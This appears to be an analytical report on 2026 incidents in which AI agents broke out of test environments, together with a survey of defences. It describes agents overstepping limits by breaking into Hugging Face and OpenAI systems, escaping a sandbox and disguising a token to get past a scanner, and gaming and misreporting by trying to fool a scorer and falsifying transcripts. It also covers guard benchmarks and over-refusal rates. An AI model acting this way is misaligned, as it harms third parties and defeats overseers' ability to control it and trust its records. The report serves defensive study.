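| Agents take over the package server, June 26 | Alert about network scanning, then an outage | OpenAI's monitoring tools and responders | One day for the scanning, nine for the takeover | Unauthorised account, added scripts and changed settings |
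| Agents break into Hugging Face, July 11–13 | Language-model triage of security data | Hugging Face | About two days | Log of more than 17,000 events |
| The same break-in, seen from OpenAI | Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored elsewhere | OpenAI | Nine days | Details that matched Hugging Face's findings, agents' transcripts |
| Agents attack OpenAI's own systems, July 19 | Alert about unusual account activity | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Same day | Not stated in detail |
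| A long-running model posts results publicly against instructions | Not stated | OpenAI, during monitored internal use | Not stated | Not stated |

### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise in its security data. Several signals together revealed the intrusion. The agents first extracted data from a production machine early on July 11, a Saturday, and Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13. The disclosure doesn't give the time of the first alert. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

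Hugging Face then had language-model agents read the log of the attacker's actions. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity, in hours rather than days. The company had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. An investigator and an attacker can submit the same text, which makes them hard to distinguish for these filters and for many detectors of harmful agents.

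Hugging Face's log showed what the attacker did but not who was running the attacker or why. On July 16, the company could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not whether it used a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. The company had stopped the attack without knowing the motive, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

Hugging Face staff interpreted the actions more charitably after OpenAI had explained what the agents were working on. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do, with some caution.

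### The warnings OpenAI had

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before July 11. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected network scanning in the research environment. Responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

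The June alert was therefore correct, and its explanation was largely right. The failure was in the decision that followed, which OpenAI doesn't explain. A hacking test produces suspicious network activity even when it goes as planned, which may have made the scanning seem less serious. An activity baseline would have had the same weakness.

Heavy use by the agents then made the package server unavailable late on July 4. Responders investigated the next day and found that someone had gained administrator control. They took the server offline, closed the flaw that had given the agents control and started a rebuilt one. However, the leaders responsible for incident response did not learn of the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7. Agents reached the internet just after midnight UTC on July 8 and had a new message board running that afternoon.

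Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. The responders treated the July compromise mainly as a server flaw. They fixed the flaw, but the agents still had the same tasks and reasons to look for another.

### Why attribution took until July 20

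On July 17, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether it had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents.

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity connected with the package server. The alert came from a separate attack in which agents were gaining control of OpenAI's own research systems, and nothing in it pointed to Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI's responders examined files that agents had stored in an account on an outside service. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among the files and contacted Hugging Face again.

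Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation. It had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account in its evidence. These matches connected the two investigations. OpenAI announced its responsibility on July 21, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

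Until then, Hugging Face had a record of the actions but did not know who was behind them. OpenAI had transcripts that explained the actions but had not searched them for an attack on an outside company. Reading one agent's reasoning could have revealed the link before either company compared server names. OpenAI had long monitored chains of thought, but had focused on its staff's use of coding agents rather than on research tests like ExploitGym.

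The timing was also partly luck. The alert that led OpenAI to discover its role in the Hugging Face break-in came from activity that was not part of the break-in. If the agents had stopped on July 13, OpenAI might have found out later, perhaps from Hugging Face.

### What METR concluded about motive

METR's investigators worked from more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board and about 1,300 agent transcripts, which included the agents' full reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

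OpenAI's report says that the agents were looking for solutions to the test online. METR concluded, more specifically, that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to calculate the flag for any task. But after reading the published paper on ExploitGym, they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. They broke into Hugging Face partly because they hoped to find other ExploitGym runs that would reveal how the scorer checked this.

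OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. As METR understands it, an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag. Nobody with only Hugging Face's log could have guessed that the intruders were trying to deceive a scorer that didn't exist.

The evidence for this motive includes which tasks the agents discussed, as well as what they wrote. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. This fits METR's account, in which agents with impossible tasks had the most reason to look for a way to cheat. It also explains why an answer key would have been little use to many of these agents, who already believed their tasks had no legitimate answer.

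The agents' motives varied. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary under the same title that learning about the scorer was the most common reason agents gave. Others sought solutions to particular tasks, or shared infrastructure and credentials. One coordinating agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs the agents had to attack, but seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection.

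Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. METR reports that agents recognised the attack as outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research and because they tended to help their "peers". A monitor that read their reasoning would have found plain statements of this, but one that checked only whether each agent was pursuing its assigned goal might have found that many were, since they still aimed to pass the test.

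### How reliable the records are

The agents also tried to falsify the records that investigators later used. They developed a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused immediately returned "SPOOFTEST" instead.

All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests. The investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones, because successful falsification would be designed to be hard to find. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. That is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs in METR's transcripts, unless OpenAI's monitors read a different log.

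The agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer and rarely seemed to want to deceive people. They also showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. This made the investigation much easier, but METR isn't sure why the agents behaved this way, and investigators can't count on it in future cases.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR estimates that the analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

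The analysis agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change to Hugging Face with an innocent-sounding description. The first analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change. A company that uses language models to monitor agents could get similarly lenient verdicts.

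The investigators checked how complete their data was by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the board. The main sequence of events and the agents' interest in the scorer are therefore well supported, but METR's finding that no agent falsified its record on a large scale is less certain.

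METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the investigation. Six closely matched questions METR had already published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI set the dates and could redact non-public information. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. The investigators could not query the main model, an internal research model that OpenAI had withdrawn. They also didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or how it had handled the warnings, so the account of those warnings is OpenAI's own.

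### Late discoveries and missing cases

Other incidents took longer to come to light. OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, on June 18. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least 44 days later, and reported it to the government on September 10. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in incidents dating back to April. The disclosure came at least three months after the first breach, but Anthropic may have discovered the breach earlier.

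These are only the incidents that somebody eventually detected, and the best-documented ones left conspicuous traces. In those, agents scanned a network, overloaded a server or attacked a company with a working detection system. Quiet misuse of permitted access would be much less likely to appear on the list. OpenAI found some earlier misconduct, including cheating during training, only when it reviewed millions of past runs knowing what to look for.

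The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of cases beyond the public ones described here, across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Without such a log, nobody can calculate what share of harmful actions the companies' monitors catch.

The incidents are also weak evidence of how often ordinary agents misbehave. The ExploitGym agents ran without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the September 20 incident came from an OpenAI training run. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It also used a model to review tool calls from some of the attack sessions, and reports that the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These are OpenAI's own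 results, and they don't include a false-positive rate.

### Monitoring whole sequences

OpenAI had already begun to monitor whole sequences of actions elsewhere in the company. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, describes an internal model built to work alone for long periods. In one test, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the test's own instructions were to post them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then posted them on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it.

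In another session, a scanner blocked the model when it tried to use a login token. The model disguised the token so that the scanner no longer recognised it, and wrote in its comments and reasoning that this was to get around the scanner. OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time was not enough. Quarry's rules address the same problem.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that checks the whole session for signs that the model is bypassing a safety boundary or a limit set by the user. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm.

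To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports, without giving counts, that the safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before and that the ones they missed were all of low severity. One of the missed actions was a command to stop every process the model was allowed to stop on the machine. It did no harm because it timed out, so the severity rating seems to reflect the outcome more than the risk.

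OpenAI had restored access to this model, with the monitor in place, several weeks before July 20. The monitor therefore seems to have covered one internal model while the ExploitGym agents ran without it.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI extended chain-of-thought monitoring to training and evaluation runs of its most advanced models, and it aims to cover every use in which a model has tools. It is also adding sensors and decoys to its research systems. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents had been on the internet for three days by then and discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made the claim when it already knew what the attack looked like.

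The change in who decides whether to pause a run may matter as much as the extra monitoring. In June, the on-call staff let a run continue after confirming that its agents were doing something they shouldn't. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, at any hour for the most severe alerts. If the staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

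On July 19, a response within an hour of the first alert would have been fast enough. Agents had read 956 stored secrets less than three hours after that alert, and OpenAI began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after it. A response within an hour would have been too slow at Hugging Face, where the agents posted the company's production credentials on their message board 26 minutes after first extracting data. Only an alarm raised before the break-in, or a control that blocked it, could have prevented that theft.

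## How do intent inference and consequence-based control compare?

Intent inference depends mainly on what the user asked for, while consequence-based control depends mainly on what an action would do. When Anthropic designed auto mode, it came close to measuring how much knowing the user's request helps the classifier. It gave the classifier three different sets of inputs and compared its decisions.

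### What knowing the request adds

When the classifier received only the agent's tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked some that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic therefore added the user's messages and released that version. Anthropic suspects that including the agent's prose and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions because a longer record is harder to read and gives the agent more room to present its actions favourably. It does not give error rates for each version.

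A force-push looks the same whether or not the user requested it, so a strict classifier that reads only the tool call will block requested and unrequested pushes alike. One that also reads the user's messages can allow a requested push, but it can also treat a vague request as permission, which explains most of the misses Anthropic examined. Reading the user's messages therefore seems to let the agent finish more of its work while making it somewhat less safe.

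This compared different inputs to one judge, not two complete systems. Even the version that read only tool calls was a language model judging how dangerous each action looked. A program with a fixed list of forbidden effects might have missed more or fewer harmful actions.

### Model judges and fixed rules on the same tasks

Several studies have each tested different defences on the same set of tasks, mostly taken from the prompt-injection benchmark AgentDojo. Their figures can be compared only within a study, because the agents, attacks and choice of tasks differ between studies.

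*CT0* (2026), which describes a language model for cybersecurity, compares two model-based guards, S1 and S2, with a fixed guard that matches text patterns. It tests them on 32 tasks, with two attacks on each. With no guard, 16 of the 64 attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 23 of the 32 tasks when it wasn't attacked. With S2, only two attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks. With S1, four attacks succeeded and the agent completed only 13 tasks.

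The pattern-matching guard stopped all 64 attacks, but the agent completed only 18 of the 64 tasks under attack, compared with 42 without a guard. The difference between zero and two successful attacks could easily be due to chance, so the drop in completed tasks is the clearer result. S1's results show that a model can disrupt legitimate work just as much as a fixed rule.

*NOMOS* (2026) found the opposite pattern. NOMOS turns a written policy into a fixed check on every tool call. In its test, 46.5% of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent and none of 288 succeeded with the check in place. Completion of harmless tasks fell by 8.3 percentage points, or four of 48 runs. The researchers also tested AgentDojo's tool filter, in which a language model reads the request and picks the tools the task needs. The filter let 11.8% of attacks through and reduced completion by 20.8 points. The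 filter chooses tools only once per task, so it can remove the payment tool but can't allow one payment and refuse another.

The quality of a fixed rule thus seems to matter more than the fact that it is fixed. A check written for a particular set of tools can be fairly precise, while a list of suspicious phrases blocks a lot of ordinary work. Good rules are also hard to write for AgentDojo, partly because its agents often have to take the target of an action from outside data (*ActGov*, 2026). If a user asks an agent to pay a bill, for example, the account number is in the bill. A rule that accepted only account numbers typed by the user would block the payment, and one that accepted any number in a document would let an attacker supply it.

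Fixed rules are much faster than a classifier's judgement. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for each part of a guard built around a small classifier. Judging permission took 74.5 milliseconds on average, while applying the explicit rules took about a hundredth of a millisecond. The paper also compares the classifier with a larger model that judged the same AgentDojo-based tasks under the same explicit rules. Neither let an attacker achieve a complete goal. The classifier spent 1.33 seconds reviewing each task and the larger model 4.80 seconds, but the agent completed 79.69% of normal tasks with the classifier and 89.06% with the larger model. If a person had to deal with the extra failures, much of the time saved could be lost.

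*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models hosted by outside companies cost an average of $0.22 per attempted decision, while a fixed gate used no tokens. The complete system, which included a sandbox, reduced attack success from 98.3% to 7.7%. Its false-denial rate was 20.4%, or 11.1% after a case-by-case review. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 5 with only written instructions stopped one of 30 harmless cases but allowed 53 of 59 attempts to get around the rules. The two experiments used different cases, so their results suggest the direction of the difference but not its size.

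The most detailed comparison covers systems that mix the approaches. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compares its own guard with two others, ARGUS and MELON, on DTAP-150, which has 50 harmless and 100 malicious tasks. AIRGuard combines limits on the agent's authority with a model's estimate of risk. ARGUS, which is not the system of the same name in Ma and colleagues' study, checks whether trustworthy evidence supports an action. MELON reruns the agent with the user's request hidden. If the agent takes the same action, MELON treats it as caused by something other than the request.

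The table gives the range across four models. The last column is the share of harmless tasks in which a language model judged that the agent or guard had clearly overreacted, for example by refusing a legitimate request.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Clear overreactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7–27% | 86–94% | 0% |
| ARGUS | 1–7% | 52–60% | 0–18% |
| MELON | 5–7% | 42–52% | 14–32% |
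| AIRGuard | 1–6% | 72–78% | 6–18% |

None of these defences is a pure fixed policy, so the results can't settle which approach is better. They do show that a defence can sharply reduce how many harmless tasks an agent completes. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, MELON left attack success at 7%, the same as with no defence, while completion of harmless tasks fell from 90% to 42%. ARGUS caused no clear overreactions with either of the two GPT models, but their completion of harmless tasks fell by 26 and 30 percentage points, a loss that an operator counting only false refusals would have missed.

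The ranking also changed with the test and the model. On AgentTrap, where the attacks come from skills and their scripts, ARGUS and AIRGuard both limited attack success to 5.5% with Sonnet 4.6, and ARGUS completed slightly more of the harmless tasks. With GPT-5.4-mini, attacks succeeded more often with ARGUS (22.0%) than with no defence (13.2%). Variation between runs may explain part of that gap, since there is no obvious reason a guard would help an attacker. Qin and colleagues, who built AIRGuard, ran all of these tests.

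When GPT-5.4-mini was given the AIRGuard policy as written instructions, with no software to enforce it, attack success on DTAP-150 fell only from 22% to 17%, compared with 4% under the full guard. The written instructions left completion unchanged at 86%, while the full guard reduced it to 75%. This supports placing the check outside the agent, which is possible with both intent inference and consequence-based control.

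### Six cases

The table applies each approach to six actions. The verdicts come from how the approaches work, not from an experiment, and assume that a judge reads its evidence correctly.

| Case | Intent inference | Consequence-based control | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks the agent to delete a named branch from the shared server | Correct: allows it | Delays it, unless the policy counts the request as approval | The exact request and who owns the branch |
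| The agent creates a temporary file that nobody asked for | May block it as unrequested | Correct: allows it | The action's real effect |
| The agent sends medical notes to an approved restaurant-booking service | Correct if the judge can read the notes | Wrong with only a list of recipients, correct with labels on the data | The type of data and what the recipient needs |
| The agent makes 100 small payments that add up to a large loss | Often wrong when judging one step at a time | Correct if a limit covers the total | The session's history and the limit |
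| A planted instruction tells the agent to upload a file to an unapproved server | Correct if the judge compares the upload with the request | Correct: blocks it | The request, or a list of approved servers |
| The agent gives a customer biased financial advice | Wrong, unless the judge also reads replies | Wrong: there is no action to check | The reply and the facts about the products |

In the first case, a clear request justifies deleting the branch only if the user has the right to delete it. If the branch belongs to a colleague, the judge needs a record of ownership, which auto mode's classifier often lacks. A gate on the server could look up the owner but might not have the request, and the best decision uses both.

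Auto mode avoids many errors of the second kind because its fixed rules allow edits inside the project folder without consulting the classifier.

The restaurant example comes from *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026). A list of approved services can't stop the medical notes from going to the booking service, because that service is on the list. A model could recognise that a restaurant has no use for medical notes, but only if it can read them. If the tool call contains only a filename, auto mode's classifier receives the name and not the contents. A fixed rule could block the transfer if somebody had labelled the file correctly.

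Harm that builds up over many steps can depend on which systems an agent combines, as well as on total amounts. Security Today (2026) describes an agent that routinely pulls data from clinical, diagnostic and administrative systems. It is authorised to use each one, but the organisation normally governs them under separate compliance boundaries. A spending limit or a count of records wouldn't detect the problem. The operator would need a rule against combining those systems, and a model judging the whole session would need information about those boundaries.

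People can easily forget to write a rule for such a combination. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested fixed limits on an agent's capabilities in AgentDojo, simulating a model that an attacker fully controlled. Eighteen attacks still succeeded, four of them because the policy had no rule for the pair of steps they used.

Biased advice is hard to catch even when an operator reviews the agent's replies. If the agent recommended a bank, a reviewer might find nothing wrong unless they also knew that a skill's publisher was earning a commission.

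### Should security be built on intent?

In August 2026, Forrester, a research firm that advises companies on technology, declared intent a security domain of its own. It defines an agent's intent as the relationship between its assigned objective, its constraints and the path it chooses over time. Forrester's scheme has five layers:

- what the maker designed the agent to do
- why the organisation deployed it
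- what someone in the user's role may ask for
- what the user wants
- which path the agent chose

Three of these layers resemble the trusted sources in the Intent Profile that Copty and colleagues proposed. The Intent Profile gives its sources a fixed order of priority, but Forrester's post doesn't rank its layers, so a security team using them would have to decide what happens when they conflict.

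Forrester argues that security teams can't govern agents by inspecting individual prompts or waiting for harmful outcomes. Its main example is the Hugging Face intrusion, in which the agents were pursuing an assigned benchmark goal. The example shows that knowing an agent's goal isn't enough. But the agents' actions were wrong because they left their test environment and entered another company's systems. An operator can forbid that and block the connections without inferring anything about the agents.

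Forrester has a better argument for inferring intent after an alert. The same deletion might call for a full investigation if an attacker caused it, or for a correction to the agent's instructions if the agent misread a request. Hugging Face contained its attacker without knowing the motive, but only OpenAI's records could explain what the agents were trying to do. Forrester wants teams to look for such explanations in reasoning traces, but customers of the main closed models usually can't get the full traces.

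Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* (2026), an interview with Itamar Apelblat, seems to take the opposite side. Apelblat is chief executive of Token Security, which sells security for agents and their accounts. He says a purpose such as "help the sales team" is too vague to enforce, so a company should turn it into rules about which systems the agent may access, what kinds of action it may take, what may trigger them, how much autonomy it has and who decides when a request falls outside those limits. If a user asks for something inconsistent with the agent's function, he says, software should block the request, restrict the agent's tools or refer the request to a person.

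The disagreement is narrower than the headline suggests. Apelblat's *The role of intent in securing AI agents* recommends basing permissions on intent, because an agent's identity doesn't determine whether it should take a particular action. Apelblat would turn intent into enforceable limits, whereas Forrester would also use it to interpret what an agent has done, and a company could do both.

Apelblat's own example shows that even detailed limits can omit a necessary check. A support ticket asks for a password reset on an administrator's account. One agent reads the account number from the ticket and passes it to a second agent, which resets the password. Resetting passwords is the second agent's job, and a support ticket is a normal trigger, so a general statement of its purpose and permitted actions would allow the reset even though nobody has checked whether the sender owns the account.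 Inferring the sender's intent from the ticket wouldn't help much, since an honest customer could have written the same words. The company needs a rule that requires checking the account against the sender's verified identity.

Tran and colleagues argue for combining fixed enforcement with rules that take context into account. Their design puts a small program called a sidecar next to each agent to intercept every message and request. The sidecar gets its policies from a central system outside the agent's reach. It sends clear-cut requests to a fixed checker and the rest to a "semantic engine", which considers the data, the agent's role, the user's intent and recent activity.

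They also want to turn some judgements about context into fixed checks. They start from Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, under which whether sharing information is acceptable depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what type of information it is and the terms of the transfer. They propose a function that takes the sender, the recipient, the task and the data's labels, and allows or blocks the transfer.

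Tran and colleagues' criticism of both approaches is sound. A list of destinations can't prevent oversharing with an approved one, and an agent can ignore a privacy rule that exists only in its prompt. But the fixed function gives the right answer only if the task and labels are right. The semantic engine can also be wrong, and they accept that an attacker might manipulate the context the agent supplies to it. They present a design without measurements, so it is unclear how many requests the fixed function could handle alone.

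### How combined systems divide the work

AIRGuard lets a model make the response to an action stricter but never grant new authority. It translates each tool call into a standard form that records the kind of action, its target, its expected effect and the content that prompted it. It then compares the action with a grant of authority, which specifies the permitted kinds of action, the permitted targets and an expiry time. Only the user's task, a trusted policy or explicit consent can provide this grant. For instance, the agent may find an email address on a web page, but the page can't authorise it to write to that address.

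For a sensitive action, AIRGuard also estimates the risk. It may inspect a script for code that reads credentials or contacts an outside server. Depending on the result, AIRGuard can ask the user, run the action in a sandbox or block it. It doesn't permit an action outside the grant, even if it estimates the risk as low. AIRGuard also keeps a history so it can react when an agent reads a secret and later tries to send data out.

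In one AgentTrap case, a skill contained a packaging script that secretly removed safety instructions from a project file. ARGUS and MELON both let the script run, MELON because this was consistent with the task. The permissions AIRGuard granted didn't include running programs, so the agent never ran the script. AIRGuard didn't have to detect the sabotage to prevent it, but the same permissions would also have stopped a harmless packaging script.

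AIRGuard still depends on judgement when a grant covers a harmful action. With the two GPT models, 17 AgentTrap attacks succeeded against it. In 11 of them, the guard failed to recognise the risk of the decisive action.

The authorisation layer that Zhu and Wang (2026) describe in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* starts from the user's request. The operator first sets a static policy with the most that the agent may ever do. For each request, a model or a set of rules then writes a certificate stating the permitted kind of action, the resources and limits such as an amount. A gateway hides tools that the certificate doesn't cover and checks the details of each proposed action. The basic rule is

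*P*<sub>session</sub>(*u*) ⪯ *P*<sub>static</sub>(*a*)

Here, *u* is the request, *a* is the application through which the agent works, and ⪯ means "permits no more than". A bad certificate can therefore never permit more than the operator's static policy allows. It can still permit more than the user asked for. The system prevents this only if the certificate is accurate and the gateway correctly estimates the action's effect.

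Suppose a user asks for a new entry for 23.50. A correct certificate covers one entry of that amount, so the gateway rejects an entry for 2,350. If the certificate leaves out the amount, the gateway can't check whether the entry's amount is right.

Zhu and Wang's results suggest that writing the certificate is the hard part. In a synthetic suite of 176 tasks with certificates written by people, the gateway accepted no action that exceeded the request. They then had three open-weight models write the certificates and plan the actions. In a separate test of how well the models interpreted requests, they identified the right kind of action 73–85% of the time but the exact resources only 18–58% of the time.

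In 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, the system accepted 40 unsafe drafts, 24 of which involved amounts larger than the user had requested. None of the 40 took effect, because drafts needed approval first. But the system also completed none of 108 harmless trials without review. It produced a draft in 36 of them, and 67 failed because the agent had made a malformed tool call. Because the system completed nothing without review, these results offer little evidence about how safe it would be with more autonomy.

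The researchers then recalculated the results as if the gateway had used stricter rules for reading certificates. No unsafe drafts remained, but the number of harmless drafts also fell from 36 to 15. Both researchers work for Accentrust and wrote the tasks and reference answers.

### Where model judgement comes back

A fixed policy gives the same result for the same input, but a language model may have helped produce the policy or the input. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, puts policy writing at the start of an agent's workflow, before the checks on identity, actions and data. A mistake at that stage affects everything after it. In ActGov, a language model writes the policies, so its misinterpretations can become permanent rules.

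Using a model this way still has advantages over asking it to approve each action. People can read and test the policy before an agent relies on it, and text that an attacker plants later can't change the finished policy. But a mistake in the policy recurs until somebody fixes it, and an attacker who finds it can exploit it repeatedly.

The same action may also need different rules for different requests. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) prepares a static policy for each purpose that developers expect users to have, and a default for everything else. The system still has to match a user's words to the right purpose. If it mistakes a request to inspect an account for a request to close it, it will apply the rules for closing an account.

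Sometimes a model also applies the rules. Auto mode lets an organisation list its trusted servers, add actions to block and make exceptions. The classifier receives these settings as part of its prompt and may misapply them, so they are not a fixed policy on effects, although they look like one.

*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) measured how reliably models follow written policies. Without the policy, Claude Sonnet 5 carried out forbidden actions in 98.5% of the scenarios designed to provoke them. With the policy in its instructions, it did so in 14.77% and wrongly refused 8.79% of harmless requests. A separate guard trained for the purpose lowered the share of forbidden actions to 8.22%.

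Changing a written rule doesn't always change a model's decision. Hu and colleagues edited rules on matters such as recipients, storage regions and data retention periods, without retraining their classifier. The part of the classifier that chooses between "compliant" and "violation" was right both before and after the edit in only 21 of 30 cases where the edit should have reversed the answer. By contrast, a program that compares a number of days with a limit would apply the new limit immediately.

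Consequence-based control also has to classify effects. A payment has a recipient and an amount that software can read directly, but a shell command may start a program whose effects are hard to predict. A gate that uses fixed patterns, as Taneja and Weber's does, can miss many rewritten commands, while one that uses a model, as AIRGuard does for sensitive actions, is subject to the model's errors.

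The user's wishes also have to be recorded as data before software can enforce them. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) specifies how to tie an approval to one exact action, so that nobody can change the action afterwards or use the approval twice. In each of 100 trials of the test software, exactly one of 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same approval succeeded. The paper states that the specification doesn't establish whether the recorded intent is what the person meant. If a model records a transfer of $5,000 when the user wanted $500, the software will enforce the wrong amount.
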